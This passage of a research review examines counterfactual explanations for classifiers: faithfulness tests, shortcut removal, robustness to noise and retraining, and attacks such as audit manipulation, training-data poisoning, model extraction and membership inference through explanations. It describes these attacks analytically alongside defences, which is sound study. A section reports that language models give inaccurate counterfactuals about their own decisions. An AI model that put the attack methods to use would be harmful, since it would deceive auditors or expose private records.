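Filtering out adversarial changes gives the viewer something meaningful to look at, but it hides the fact that an invisible change would also have reversed the decision. A radiologist who sees a counterfactual with a large shadow on the lung may think the classifier needs that much evidence to report a disease, when a faint pattern in the pixels would have been enough.

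One view is that such patterns are noise and an explanation should leave them out. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that a counterfactual should follow the main variations in the classifier's output, not local irregularities that reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Their method, SCE, trains a smoothed copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, but uses the original classifier's decision to determine when to stop. On one synthetic dataset, SCE reversed every decision with the smoothing and only 2% of them without it.

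Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, want an audit to expose small changes that switch the classifier's label from "healthy" to "diseased" without resembling any disease.

Which view is right depends on who is using the counterfactual. A developer checking whether a classifier uses hair or background has little use for invisible patterns, but an operator deciding how far to trust the classifier should know about them, because filtering them out makes the decision look more stable than it is.

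Filtering lowered LDCE's flip rate by about 15 percentage points, so at least 1,400 of the 10,000 photographs changed class only when the filter was off. These flips were not necessarily all adversarial, because the filter may also have removed genuine features that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the target class, or restricted the search too much to reach it.

The drop doesn't measure the classifier's weakness either. A photograph that changed class with the filter on may be just as easy to flip with an invisible change, and with an ordinary network such as ResNet-50, most such photographs probably are. To inform an operator of this weakness, a developer would have to run a separate unfiltered attack on each image and report both the visible counterfactual and the smallest change that flips the class.

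### Planting features with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which features a real image classifier uses, so researchers build datasets that let them know this in advance. In the SCE experiments, Bender and colleagues used images of a small square on a plain background. The correct class depends on the square's brightness, which is strongly correlated with the background's brightness in the training data. The classifier learns to use the background's brightness instead because the background covers more pixels. The researchers also added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that its presence correlated with smiling.

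They then measured whether the counterfactuals change the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions:

dominant rate = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and R_actual is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the background outweighs the square in 90% of images but changes in only 45% of counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 50%. On the squares, SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. DiME reversed the decision on 31.9% of the images, but by this measure it never changed the feature the classifier mainly used.

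The test works only if the classifier learned the planted shortcut. A later experiment on the same dataset supports the assumption that it did. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, averaged a classifier's accuracy over the four combinations of bright or dark square and bright or dark background. A classifier that used only the background would get two combinations right and two wrong, for an average of 50%. Theirs scored 51.1%. However, planted features are much simpler than most features of real photographs, so a method that finds them may miss subtler ones.

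### Blurring the counterfactual

Another test is to alter the finished counterfactual slightly and check whether the new decision holds. If the decision depended on a fine pattern of pixels, blurring should destroy the pattern and restore the old decision. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to handwritten digits. Validity fell from 100% to 61% for ExpGAN and from 100% to 79% for C3LT, two methods that use generators, but only to 99% for the paper's own method, Mirror-CFE.

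In the same experiments, the test also missed many adversarial changes. On images of blood cells, 99% of the changes made by PGD, a standard adversarial attack, survived the blurring. Chowdhury and colleagues judged by eye that some of Mirror-CFE's first valid counterfactuals for clothes and blood cells were adversarial, yet 99% of that group passed too. Blurring can also change the classifier's decision by itself. For a method called CEM, it raised the share of blood cell images in the target class from 14% to 44%.

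### Aiming at the classifier's own boundary

Mirror-CFE starts from the list of numbers z that the classifier computes for an image just before its final layer. At that point the boundary between two classes is flat, so the method can calculate the shortest way across it. If w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, the new list is

z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

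The paper's formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is correct only when ‖w‖ is 1. At k = 0.5 the result lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is z reflected across the boundary, with the two class probabilities swapped. For the invented lender, k = 0.5 gives the same change as DeepFool, and k = 1 doubles that change, moving the score from −1 to 1.

A second network, G, then turns z_k into a picture. To measure faithfulness, Chowdhury and colleagues run the picture through the classifier's earlier layers, F, and compute how far it lands from the intended point:

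‖z_k − F(G(z_k))‖

They also compare the class probabilities with the intended ones. They report these scores only for Mirror-CFE because the other methods don't specify an intended point, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods.

A counterfactual image can mislead even when it matches the intended point exactly. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained G to keep the counterfactual close to the original image, it learned to produce adversarial examples, which met every requirement without visibly changing the image. They replaced that penalty with one that keeps the relative distances between images similar to those between the lists of numbers that represent them. This improves the images, but as with any generator, a designer's choice determines what the viewer sees.

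### Flipping a retrained model

The non-adversarial rate, which Bender and Morik also used for DiDAE, tests counterfactuals on a new network trained to imitate the original. In the SCE experiments, Bender and colleagues calculated it as

non-adversarial rate = flips that also flip the new network / all flips

Each cell in the table gives three percentages, in this order: the flip rate, the non-adversarial rate, and their product, which is the share of all images that changed class for both networks.

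| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0; 98.0; 97.0 | 100; 91.0; 91.0 | 100; 78.0; 78.0 | 81.0; 92.6; 75.0 |
| Blond hair | 51.0; 80.4; 41.0 | 92.0; 64.1; 59.0 | 75.0; 52.3; 39.2 | 91.0; 97.8; 89.0 |
| Smile with copyright tag | 34.0; 55.9; 19.0 | 88.5; 12.4; 11.0 | 57.5; 14.8; 8.5 | 94.0; 100; 94.0 |
| Squares | 3.4; 100; 3.4 | 31.9; 28.4; 9.1 | 24.0; 36.7; 8.8 | 100; 96.1; 96.1 |
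| Cancer in tissue samples | 56.5; 29.2; 16.5 | 93.0; 44.6; 41.5 | 77.5; 60.0; 46.5 | 53.0; 100; 53.0 |

Both rates are needed to judge a method. DiME reversed 88.5% of decisions on the tagged faces, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the new network. ACE's non-adversarial rate on the squares is perfect but covers only 3.4% of the images. SCE has the highest product of the two rates on every task except smiles, where it has the lowest.

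The test is harder to interpret as a measure of faithfulness, because the new network is not the one being explained. A change that flips only the original network's prediction depends on that network's particular weights. It is a poor guide to what the classifier learned from the training data, but it still shows how the classifier that the hospital or bank is using behaves.

Passing the test doesn't rule out an adversarial change either. In the invented photograph with 150,528 pixel values, an invisible change raised the score by 5.9. Suppose an imitation also scores the photograph at −3, and its weights have the same sizes as the original's but not always the same signs. The invisible change would flip the imitation's answer too if the signs agreed for a little over 75% of the pixel values. Two networks that learn to give the same answers could easily agree that often.

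The test also favours SCE, which already uses an imitation of the classifier in its search. The test measures whether a change transfers between similar models. Transfer is useful evidence that the change involves a learned feature, but it isn't a direct measure of faithfulness.

### Checking against new photographs

A more direct check is to treat the counterfactual as a hypothesis and test it on real images. Farid and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified and used LDCE to change them until the network classified them correctly. LDCE gave a white head to a young bald eagle that the network had classified as a kite. Other counterfactuals suggested that the network misclassifies painted wooden spoons as maracas and closed-toe sandals as running shoes.

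They first tried to create more test images with an editing program, but it often failed to follow the instructions. So they searched the internet for photographs, apparently 50 for each suspected error. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted spoons and 48% of the closed sandals. They then retrained the network's last layer on half the photographs, which reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%.

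The check used real photographs and the original classifier, so it avoids both main objections to the other tests. It shows that the network has trouble with these kinds of objects, but not why, because young eagles differ from adults in more than their heads. Farid and colleagues also give no error rates for adult eagles, plain spoons or open sandals. ResNet-50 gets roughly a fifth to a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, so an error rate of 88% is striking, but 48% is less so. The retraining doesn't show the cause either, since more pictures of young eagles would probably help whatever the reason for the errors.

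### Finding and removing shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data only by accident. Researchers call a classifier that uses one a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In their work on such classifiers, Bender and colleagues use counterfactuals to remove shortcuts with a procedure called CFKD:

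1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher who knows the subject whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has, add the counterfactual to the training data under its new class. If it hasn't, add it under the original class.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

One test of CFKD used 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and sorting by size alone would get 82% of the images right. The original classifier's average accuracy over the four combinations of class and size was 65.9%, and its counterfactuals mainly changed the size of the follicle. CFKD raised the average to 83.9%, and the new counterfactuals changed the cells instead. The best competing method reached 79.8%, even though it received labels identifying the shortcut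 and CFKD did not. On tissue samples in which cancer correlated with the hospital, CFKD raised the average from 55.3% to 78.7%, while the best competing method reached 81.3%.

These repairs are indirect evidence of faithfulness. If the counterfactuals had shown only the generator's tendencies, correcting them should not have helped much. The extra images alone don't explain the improvement, because the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the teacher answered at random. But in most of the experiments, the "teacher" was a network trained on data without the shortcut, so the corrections relied on information that a real developer would not have. Humans acted as teachers only in a test with the squares.

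The results also depend on the counterfactual method. CFKD improved the tissue classifier when it used SCE, made no difference with ACE, and made the classifier worse with DiME or FastDiME. On the squares, FastDiME raised accuracy from 51.1% to 88.1%, but in the earlier SCE experiments, a repair with FastDiME on the same kind of images slightly increased errors. The same group ran both experiments, so a method's usefulness for repairs seems to vary a lot with the set-up.

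A newer version of DiDAE, described in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), looks for shortcuts by editing images along one concept at a time, using a public dictionary of 6,144 visual concepts. An edit counts only if it reverses the original classifier's decision and the finished image shows more or less of the concept. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the method found graffiti, a shortcut other researchers had already identified, and a new one automatically labeled "tracks". The images showed that this label was misleading, because the concept was a central view along a receding track, not rails in general. One round of CFKD then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

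This check is more convincing than the non-adversarial rate because it uses the classifier being explained instead of an imitation. However, a person still has to interpret the pictures, and one edit may change several things at once.

### The same problem in tables

With tabular data, a counterfactual can describe the classifier accurately and still reflect an accident of training. Suppose the invented lender switches to a neural network that approves a small group of applicants with incomes around 31 and debts around 11 because its training data lacked similar cases. The counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 would then be to earn 1 more and owe 1 more.

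Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A justified one has a continuous path to a real case that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class, and the classifier must assign every point on the path to that class too. In practice, a program checks for a path by looking for a chain of closely spaced points. No such chain leads out of the pocket, because refusals surround it. They found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most of the methods they examined didn't distinguish them from justified ones.

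An unjustified counterfactual can still be faithful, since the network really would approve the applicant in the pocket. As with invisible changes to images, this is bad advice for an applicant, but a developer would want to know that the pocket exists.

Methods that use a generative model to avoid such pockets bring back the original problem. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that a separate generator can make an explanation look plausible even when the classifier has learned nothing plausible about the data. Their method, ECCCo, therefore draws its idea of a typical case from the classifier itself. It starts from random inputs and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the score for the target class, with some noise added. A counterfactual counts as faithful if it is close,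 on average, to the resulting samples:

unfaithfulness(x′) = average distance from x′ to the samples

The counterfactuals are then only as plausible as the classifier allows, so implausible ones are a warning about the classifier.

This meaning of faithfulness differs from the one in the image tests. Treating the original linear lender's score as a logit, with incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, would give samples with an average income of about 90 and an average debt of about 5. The debt-only counterfactual, with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, is 7.5 MADs from that average on income alone, so it would score badly even though it correctly describes the smallest debt repayment that secures approval. ECCCo's measure is better suited to judging whether a classifier has learned sensible classes than to checking a single statement about its boundary.

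### Language models explaining themselves

A language model can act as a classifier and then write its own counterfactual, without a separate generator. But nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations by asking models to make a prediction about a case, then alter the case so that the prediction would change. They gave the altered case back to the model to check whether its prediction did change.

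The models usually produced valid counterfactuals but made far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they typically changed too little to alter the prediction. This pattern held across several models and datasets.

Suppose a language model made the same decisions as the invented lender. If asked why it refused the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, it might answer that it would have approved an income of 80 and no debt. That answer would be true, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. If asked for the smallest change, the model might suggest reducing the debt to 8, but the application would still score −0.6 and be refused.

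A user can easily catch the second kind of error by submitting the altered case in a new conversation. To catch the first kind, the user has to search for closer cases that the model would also approve, which the explanation was meant to make unnecessary. Mayne and colleagues tested models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a user can't tell from the wording of an explanation whether it is accurate.

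## What small input changes and deliberate attacks do to counterfactuals

A person who relies on a counterfactual may not get the result they expected, even if it describes the classifier accurately. An applicant's income may change before they reapply, or they may make only some of the changes listed in the explanation. Someone may also have tampered with the model, its training data or the input.

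### Similar applicants, different advice

Two applicants in nearly the same position might expect nearly the same advice. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure how far a method falls short of this. They disturb a case slightly at random, compute a new counterfactual and average its distance from the old one:

local instability = E[d(x_cf, x′_cf)]

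Here x_cf is the counterfactual for the original case, and x′_cf is the one for the disturbed case. A value near zero means the advice hardly changes.

For a linear classifier, they derive an instability of exactly d − 1 when the search minimises straight-line distance, the noise in each of d features has a variance of 1, and d(·,·) is the squared distance. Every nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so only noise along the boundary moves it, and it moves by the same amount as that noise. There are d − 1 directions along the boundary. The invented lender has two features and so an instability of 1, while a lender with 20 features would have an instability of 19.

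Artelt and colleagues call this a "curse of dimensionality". That overstates the problem, because the same noise moves the applicant's own data by an average squared distance of d, slightly more than it moves the counterfactual.

Their experiments fit this reading. The table gives the results for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, on three standard datasets. All distances are sums of absolute changes. Noise with a variance of 1 changes each feature by about 0.8 on average, and the third column is calculated from this figure.

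| Dataset | Features | Expected movement of the input | Movement of the nearest counterfactual | Movement of the plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The nearest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did. The plausible ones, which had to lie where the data are dense enough, moved 82% less on the wine data but only 6% and 9% less on the other two datasets. Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible counterfactuals because they consider them more robust and fairer to individuals. But a method could achieve zero instability by ignoring the applicant and showing everyone the same typical approved case.

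Sudden jumps in the counterfactual are more troubling, and they can occur even with an exact search, which can't get stuck in a local minimum. The neural network in the loan-term example approves terms of 20 and 34 months and rejects everything in between. The nearest approved term is 20 months for an applicant who asks for 26 and 34 months for one who asks for 28. A 2-month difference in the request therefore changes the suggested term by 14 months.

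Yet both applicants have to change the term by 6 months, so neither has the harder task. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Robustness to input changes requires similar people to get similar counterfactuals, while fairness requires them to face similarly difficult changes. The survey also cites a result by Leofante and Potyka that methods returning a single counterfactual may be unable to guarantee this kind of robustness. They propose returning a varied set instead. If both applicants saw both terms, they would have the same advice and could choose for themselves.

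### Following the advice imperfectly

The invented lender's applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, learns that repaying 5 would get them approved. If they repay only 4.5, their score is 3 − 1.1 − 2 = −0.1, and the lender refuses them again. The same happens if they repay the full 5 but their income falls by 1 in the meantime. In both cases, repaying another 0.5 would be enough.

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, separate setbacks in features a person is trying to change from setbacks in features that were supposed to stay the same. A person can always make up for the first kind by going further in the same direction, but the second kind may be permanent. In their data on reoffending, for instance, court delays can make a prisoner up to two years older.

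They used five datasets, covering credit risk, income, house prices, productivity and reoffending, and specified by hand the setbacks that might affect each feature. Savings, for example, might end up 10% above or below the plan. They applied 100 random setbacks to each counterfactual and, whenever the decision was no longer favourable, added the effort of returning to the intended point. For counterfactuals chosen without allowing for setbacks, the total effort was generally 5 to 10 times what was planned, and on the income data it could exceed 100 times.

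These ratios are high partly because some of the plans were so small. If an applicant has to repay only 0.05 and then loses 1 of income, they must repay another 0.5, for a total of 11 times the original plan. Virgolin and Fracaros also count the full change needed to return to the exact point originally intended, although a closer approved case may exist.

Their remedy is to allow for setbacks during the search. For features the person has to change, the search adds the largest plausible setback to the cost of each candidate. This worked well on every dataset, and on the income data it reduced the cost ratio by two orders of magnitude. For features that should stay the same, the search tests each candidate against 64 random disturbances and penalises the candidates that fail. This was less reliable, and on the credit data it was sometimes no better than ignoring setbacks.

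Robust advice takes more effort to follow even when nothing goes wrong, between 1 and 7 times as much as the original plan. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how likely a setback is. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2023 method that lets the person choose an acceptable failure rate. Suppose the applicant's repayments typically miss their target by about 0.5 in either direction (a normal distribution with that standard deviation). If the applicant aims for exactly 5, they fail half the time. Aiming for 5.8 reduces the failure rate to about 5%, and aiming for 6.2 reduces it to about 1%.

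It isn't known which of these people would choose. None of the studies in the survey included an experiment with users.

### Advice that holds for every nearby version of a person

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, set a stricter standard. They require the advice to work for every version of the person within a distance ε of the reported data:

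h(CF(x′, a)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x)

Here B(x) is the set of nearby versions, a is the recommended action, CF(x′, a) is what a person with data x′ becomes after taking that action, and h is the classifier, which outputs 1 for a favourable decision. The definition allows for causal effects, so a version of the person with a lower income may also have lower savings.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that the action requiring the least effort fails this standard for any ε above zero, provided that larger changes take more effort and that anyone who can make a change can also make part of it. This action takes the person exactly to the decision boundary, because if it took them any further, a smaller action would have been enough. Some nearby version of the person who takes the same action therefore always ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

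For people in five datasets, the researchers generated the advice that required the least change, then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that would invalidate it. The perturbations ranged from 0.01 to 0.000001, with features measured in standard deviations. For age in the Adult dataset, this corresponds to between seven weeks and seven minutes. These sizes mostly reflect how precisely the search had located the decision boundary. Even a small safety margin would protect against perturbations this small.

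For a linear classifier, they give a formula for the margin. If the features don't affect each other and ε is a straight-line distance, robust advice for a classifier with threshold b is the same as ordinary advice for one with the higher threshold

b′ = b + ε‖w‖

For the invented lender, ‖w‖ is 0.224. To guard against any combination of changes with a total size of 1, the applicant needs a score of 0.224 instead of 0, which means repaying 6.12 instead of 5. In the worst case, their income turns out 0.45 lower and their debt 0.89 higher than expected, which brings the score down to 0.

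This margin adds 22% to the applicant's repayment, which is also the upper limit that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derive for the increase in this case. The limit is ε‖w‖ divided by the rise in score that the original advice produces, so the percentage increase is largest for people who were almost approved. Someone who needed to repay only 0.5 would now have to repay 1.62, more than three times as much.

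No such formula exists for neural networks, so their method looks for a nearby version of the person for whom the current advice fails, adjusts the advice, and repeats. It was effective against changes of 0.001 and 0.01 standard deviations. At 0.1 and 0.5, some of the advice was still fragile, because the search doesn't always find the worst nearby version.

A lender could instead promise to approve everyone who follows the advice, whatever else has changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this can hurt both the lender and the applicant. If an applicant's working hours fall before they get the loan, they may default and go bankrupt. This is a good objection when the changes are large, but a lender could easily honour its promise when the score falls short by only 0.01.

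They also suggest that the lender take on some of the burden by training the classifier to depend more on features people can change and behave more like a linear model near the data. This raised the share of people for whom the search found robust advice by up to 100%, and following the advice generally took similar or less effort than with ordinary training. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and not at all on the other three.

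### Audits that miss unfair treatment

An auditor can use counterfactuals to check a model for discrimination by comparing how much two groups would have to change to get the favourable decision. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can look fair in such an audit even when one group can get that decision with much smaller changes than the other.

The hidden advantage is the size of the change that the audit found the favoured group needed, divided by the size of the change it really needed. This ratio was between 2.3 and 20.1 on data about crime in US communities, depending on the search method, and between 1.8 and 2.2 on German credit data. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so an accuracy check would probably not have exposed them.

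Slack and colleagues then tried several defences on the crime data, first changing where the audit's search begins. The table gives the results for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Each row is for a model designed to deceive that version of the search. An unmodified model had an accuracy of 81.2%.

| Starting point of the search | Hidden advantage | Accuracy of the manipulated model (%) |
|---|---|---|
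| The case itself | 20.1 times | 80.9 |
| The average of the cases with a favourable prediction | 16.9 times | 81.4 |
| A random point | 4.3 times | 80.2 |
| The case with random noise added | 1.2 times | 75.3 |

Adding noise almost removed the advantage. The manipulated model also became less accurate, which Slack and colleagues present as a drawback of this defence. But an auditor's choice of starting point can't change the accuracy of an honest model, so the loss is more of a problem for the manipulator, who has to accept a noticeably worse model. For DiCE, a random starting point reduced the advantage only from 4.5 to 3.4, so a defence that works for one search method may do little for another.

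A second defence was to let the search change fewer features. As Slack and colleagues reduced the number from 99 to 59, the manipulation became less effective, with little effect on accuracy. The third was to use a smaller model. With a quarter of the parameters, the advantage fell substantially, but accuracy also dropped from 80% to 72%. A limit on size would apply to every model, so honest owners would lose accuracy too.

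The manipulation also assumes that the model's owner knows which search method the auditor will use. An auditor could keep the method secret, but Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a manipulation designed for one method would also work against another. Exact search should be the safest choice when the model is small enough, because its result doesn't depend on a starting point and it would find an easier way to change the model's decision if one existed.

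### Poisoned training data

Someone who can't change the model directly may still be able to add cases to its training data. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied whether this could make favourable decisions harder to reach. The added cases look realistic but carry the unfavourable label. When the owner retrains the classifier, its decision boundary moves away from the people it refuses. If this raised the invented lender's threshold from 0 to 0.3, the applicant would have to repay 6.5 instead of 5.

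They tested three types of classifier on German credit data, diabetes patient data and the crime data, which gives nine combinations for each counterfactual method. Cost is the sum of absolute changes. The table shows the change in median cost at the poisoning level they report for each method.

| Counterfactual method | Amount of poisoning | Change in cost | Combinations in which cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
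| Nearest real case | 10% | +0.64 to +9.81 | 9 of 9 |
| DiCE | 10% | +0.66 to +9.45 | 9 of 9 |
| Search guided by prototypes | 20% | +0.38 to +14.22 | 9 of 9 |
| FACE | 40% | −0.91 to +15.24 | 6 of 9 |

These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the cost rose by a tenth or doubled. The largest increases were on the crime data, which has 100 features and therefore more terms to add up. Ten percent is also a lot of data, roughly 80 invented applicants among 800 real ones in the credit experiment. Adding that many seems easier with data collected from the internet than with a bank's own records.

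FACE and the prototype method needed more poisoning. Artelt and colleagues suggest that aiming for plausible counterfactuals may make a method more stable. But FACE also had the largest increase, so plausibility is at best a partial defence.

Poisoning only one group's data widened the gap between the groups in how much change counterfactuals required in 35 of 36 combinations, though often only slightly. DiCE needed more poison to show this effect (40% instead of 10%), as did the prototype method (50% instead of 20%). The groups' data probably overlap so much that it is hard to move the boundary for only one group.

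Artelt and colleagues tried to find the poisoned cases with two standard outlier detectors, but both found a smaller share of them than random guessing would have. The classifiers became less accurate as the amount of poisoned data increased. A drop in accuracy could therefore warn of an attack, but accuracy also falls for other reasons. Artelt and colleagues leave defences to future research.

Checking whether the explanations are faithful would not reveal the attack either, because a counterfactual that requires the applicant to repay 6.5 is correct for the poisoned classifier. A more promising check would be to keep a fixed set of refused cases and measure how much change their counterfactuals require before and after each retraining. A sudden increase, especially for one group, would be a reason to inspect the new data.

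### What explanations give away

Other attackers only submit cases and read the answers. An ordinary decision shows them which side of the boundary a case is on, but a nearest counterfactual gives them a point on the boundary.

Two explanations are enough to recover the invented lender's whole rule. The applicant with an income of 30 has to reduce their debt to 5. Suppose another applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, has to reduce their debt to 10. The only straight line through both points is income = 20 + 2 × debt, which is the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with 20 features, 20 explanations would usually be enough.

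More complex classifiers require more queries. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy of a model on the original's predictions and counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues made this more efficient by also requesting a counterfactual for each counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that enough nearest counterfactuals can approximate any convex boundary.

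A company may regard such a copy as theft, but a regulator or journalist could use the same technique to examine a model that its owner won't disclose. It is harder to find a benefit in membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a classifier was trained on cancer patients' records, membership alone reveals something about a person's health.

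Membership inference uses the distance between a case and its counterfactual. Training can push the decision boundary away from the training cases, so their counterfactuals may be further away than those of similar cases that were not used in training. An earlier study by Pawelczyk and colleagues also used this distance, and found that with some counterfactual methods the training cases can instead be closer to their counterfactuals.

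Hamdache and colleagues show that such an attack can need only one query per person, after calibration on as few as 30 cases whose membership is known. They tested their method on four tabular and two image datasets, using LIME, three counterfactual methods for tables and two for images. Its highest success rate was 0.95. Previous attacks without access to explanations needed many queries per person or a lot of preparation, up to a million queries in one case.

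Even an attack with a high success rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for both members and non-members, but only 1% of the people tested were in the training data. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about 16% of those flagged would be members. Hamdache and colleagues cite earlier research by Carlini and colleagues, who argue that averages can hide what matters in practice and that researchers should judge these attacks at low false-alarm rates. The attacker must also obtain those 30 cases with known membership.

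Limiting the number of queries makes it harder to copy a model, but an attack that makes only one query per person looks like normal use. Differential privacy is a more fundamental defence that adds enough noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the model, though this usually reduces accuracy. Virgolin and Fracaros mention a study of counterfactuals for support vector machines, a type of classifier, trained this way.

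The owner could also make the explanations less precise. If the invented lender rounded repayments up to a multiple of 2, it would tell the applicant to repay 6 instead of 5, and an attacker would learn only that the boundary lies between 4 and 6. The applicant would pay 20% more than necessary but would gain some protection against small setbacks. Adding a fixed margin of 0.224 to every score would hide much less, because the attacker would recover a line parallel to the true boundary.

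### Explaining an attacked image

An attacker can also alter the input before anyone asks for an explanation. Suppose the photograph with 150,528 pixel values shows a harmless mole and scores −3, where a positive score means "melanoma". The attacker shifts every value by one level of brightness, which nobody can see, and the score rises to 2.9. A doctor then asks what would have made the classifier call the mole harmless.

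A plain gradient search would undo about half of the attack, which is enough to bring the score back to 0. The doctor would see two pictures that look identical. This would be a disappointing explanation, but it would correctly suggest that nothing visible accounts for the diagnosis.

A diffusion method could be more misleading. Its denoising tends to remove such a faint pattern, so the classifier may label the mole harmless before any guidance has taken effect. A method that stopped as soon as the decision changed would return almost the same picture, but LDCE rescales the classifier's gradient to a fixed length at every step, so it could keep pushing the image towards "harmless". If it made the mole lighter, the doctor might conclude that the dark colour had caused the original decision.

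Restricting the changes to a small region brings back most of the attack, because CLEAR copies everything outside the region from the factual image, which here is the attacked one. If the region covered 5% of the photograph, 95% of the attack would return and add about 5.6 to the score. CLEAR would then have to change the mole visibly to offset an invisible pattern in the surrounding skin, and the doctor would wrongly look for the cause in the mole.

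These outcomes follow from how the methods work, and experiments on attacked images might turn out differently. They suggest checking an image by passing it through the diffusion model without guidance and running the classifier on the result. If the picture looks the same but the decision has changed, the original decision probably depended on something that a visible counterfactual would not reveal. Some unattacked images would also fail, because denoising can remove real detail. An attacker who expects the check can look for changes that remain after denoising, as ACE does when it generates a counterfactual.

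## Whether counterfactuals survive retraining

An applicant can follow a counterfactual exactly, with no attacker involved, and still be refused because the lender has since retrained its classifier. Lenders retrain to add new data, correct errors, change the model's settings or remove the records of people who ask for deletion. In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) coined the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for cases where retraining invalidates the efforts of someone who did what the explanation recommended.

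### Why the nearest counterfactual is so exposed

Suppose the invented lender retrains and the constant in its formula falls from −2 to −2.3. The applicant who repaid 5 now scores 3 − 1 − 2.3 = −0.3, so the lender refuses them again. A much smaller fall would also have led to a refusal, because the nearest counterfactual scores exactly 0.

The same fall changes few other decisions. Among approved applicants, it reverses the decision only for those who scored between 0 and 0.3, and most people's scores are probably further from the boundary. But everyone who followed a nearest counterfactual is in that group. A lender could therefore find that its new model agrees with the old one about almost everybody, and not notice that the change has invalidated most of the advice it gave.

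To guard against a fall of up to 0.5 in the constant, the applicant needs a score of 0.5 under the current formula. That means repaying 7.5 instead of 5, so the distance is 1.5 instead of 1.0. The extra repayment is unnecessary if the constant never falls.

A change in the constant shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, but the effect of a change in a weight depends on the applicant's value for that feature. If the weight on income fell from 0.1 to 0.09, the score of an applicant with an income of 30 would drop by 0.3, and that of an applicant with an income of 80 would drop by 0.8. Any method for generating counterfactuals meant to survive retraining therefore needs an assumption about how the model will change, and existing methods differ mainly in this assumption.

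### Equally accurate models

A model can also change when the data stays the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable. These models may be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same individual, which researchers call model multiplicity.

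Suppose a second formula predicts repayment just as well as the lender's:

score = 0.2 × income − 0.1 × debt − 6

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores −0.4 under the first formula and 0.8 under the second, so the decision depends on which formula the lender happened to choose. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores −1 under both. Repaying 5 raises this applicant's score to 0 under the first formula but only to −0.5 under the second. The nearest change that satisfies both is to earn 3.33 more and repay 3.33, at a distance of 1.08. This is only 8% further than the original advice, but a search that uses only the first formula would still return the original advice because it is nearer.

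Jiang and colleagues treat multiplicity as a separate problem from model change, because it needs no shift in the data and the alternative models can be of different types. They cite Pawelczyk and others, who observed in 2020 that a counterfactual for one model is likely to fail on the alternatives. The two problems are much the same for the applicant. If the lender retrains a neural network on the same data from new random starting weights, it may replace one good model with another that classifies the applicant differently.

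### Preparing for the worst change

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching for a counterfactual that works even under the worst plausible change to the model. Their method, ROAR, solves

min over x″, max over δ in Δ: ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ · c(x, x″)

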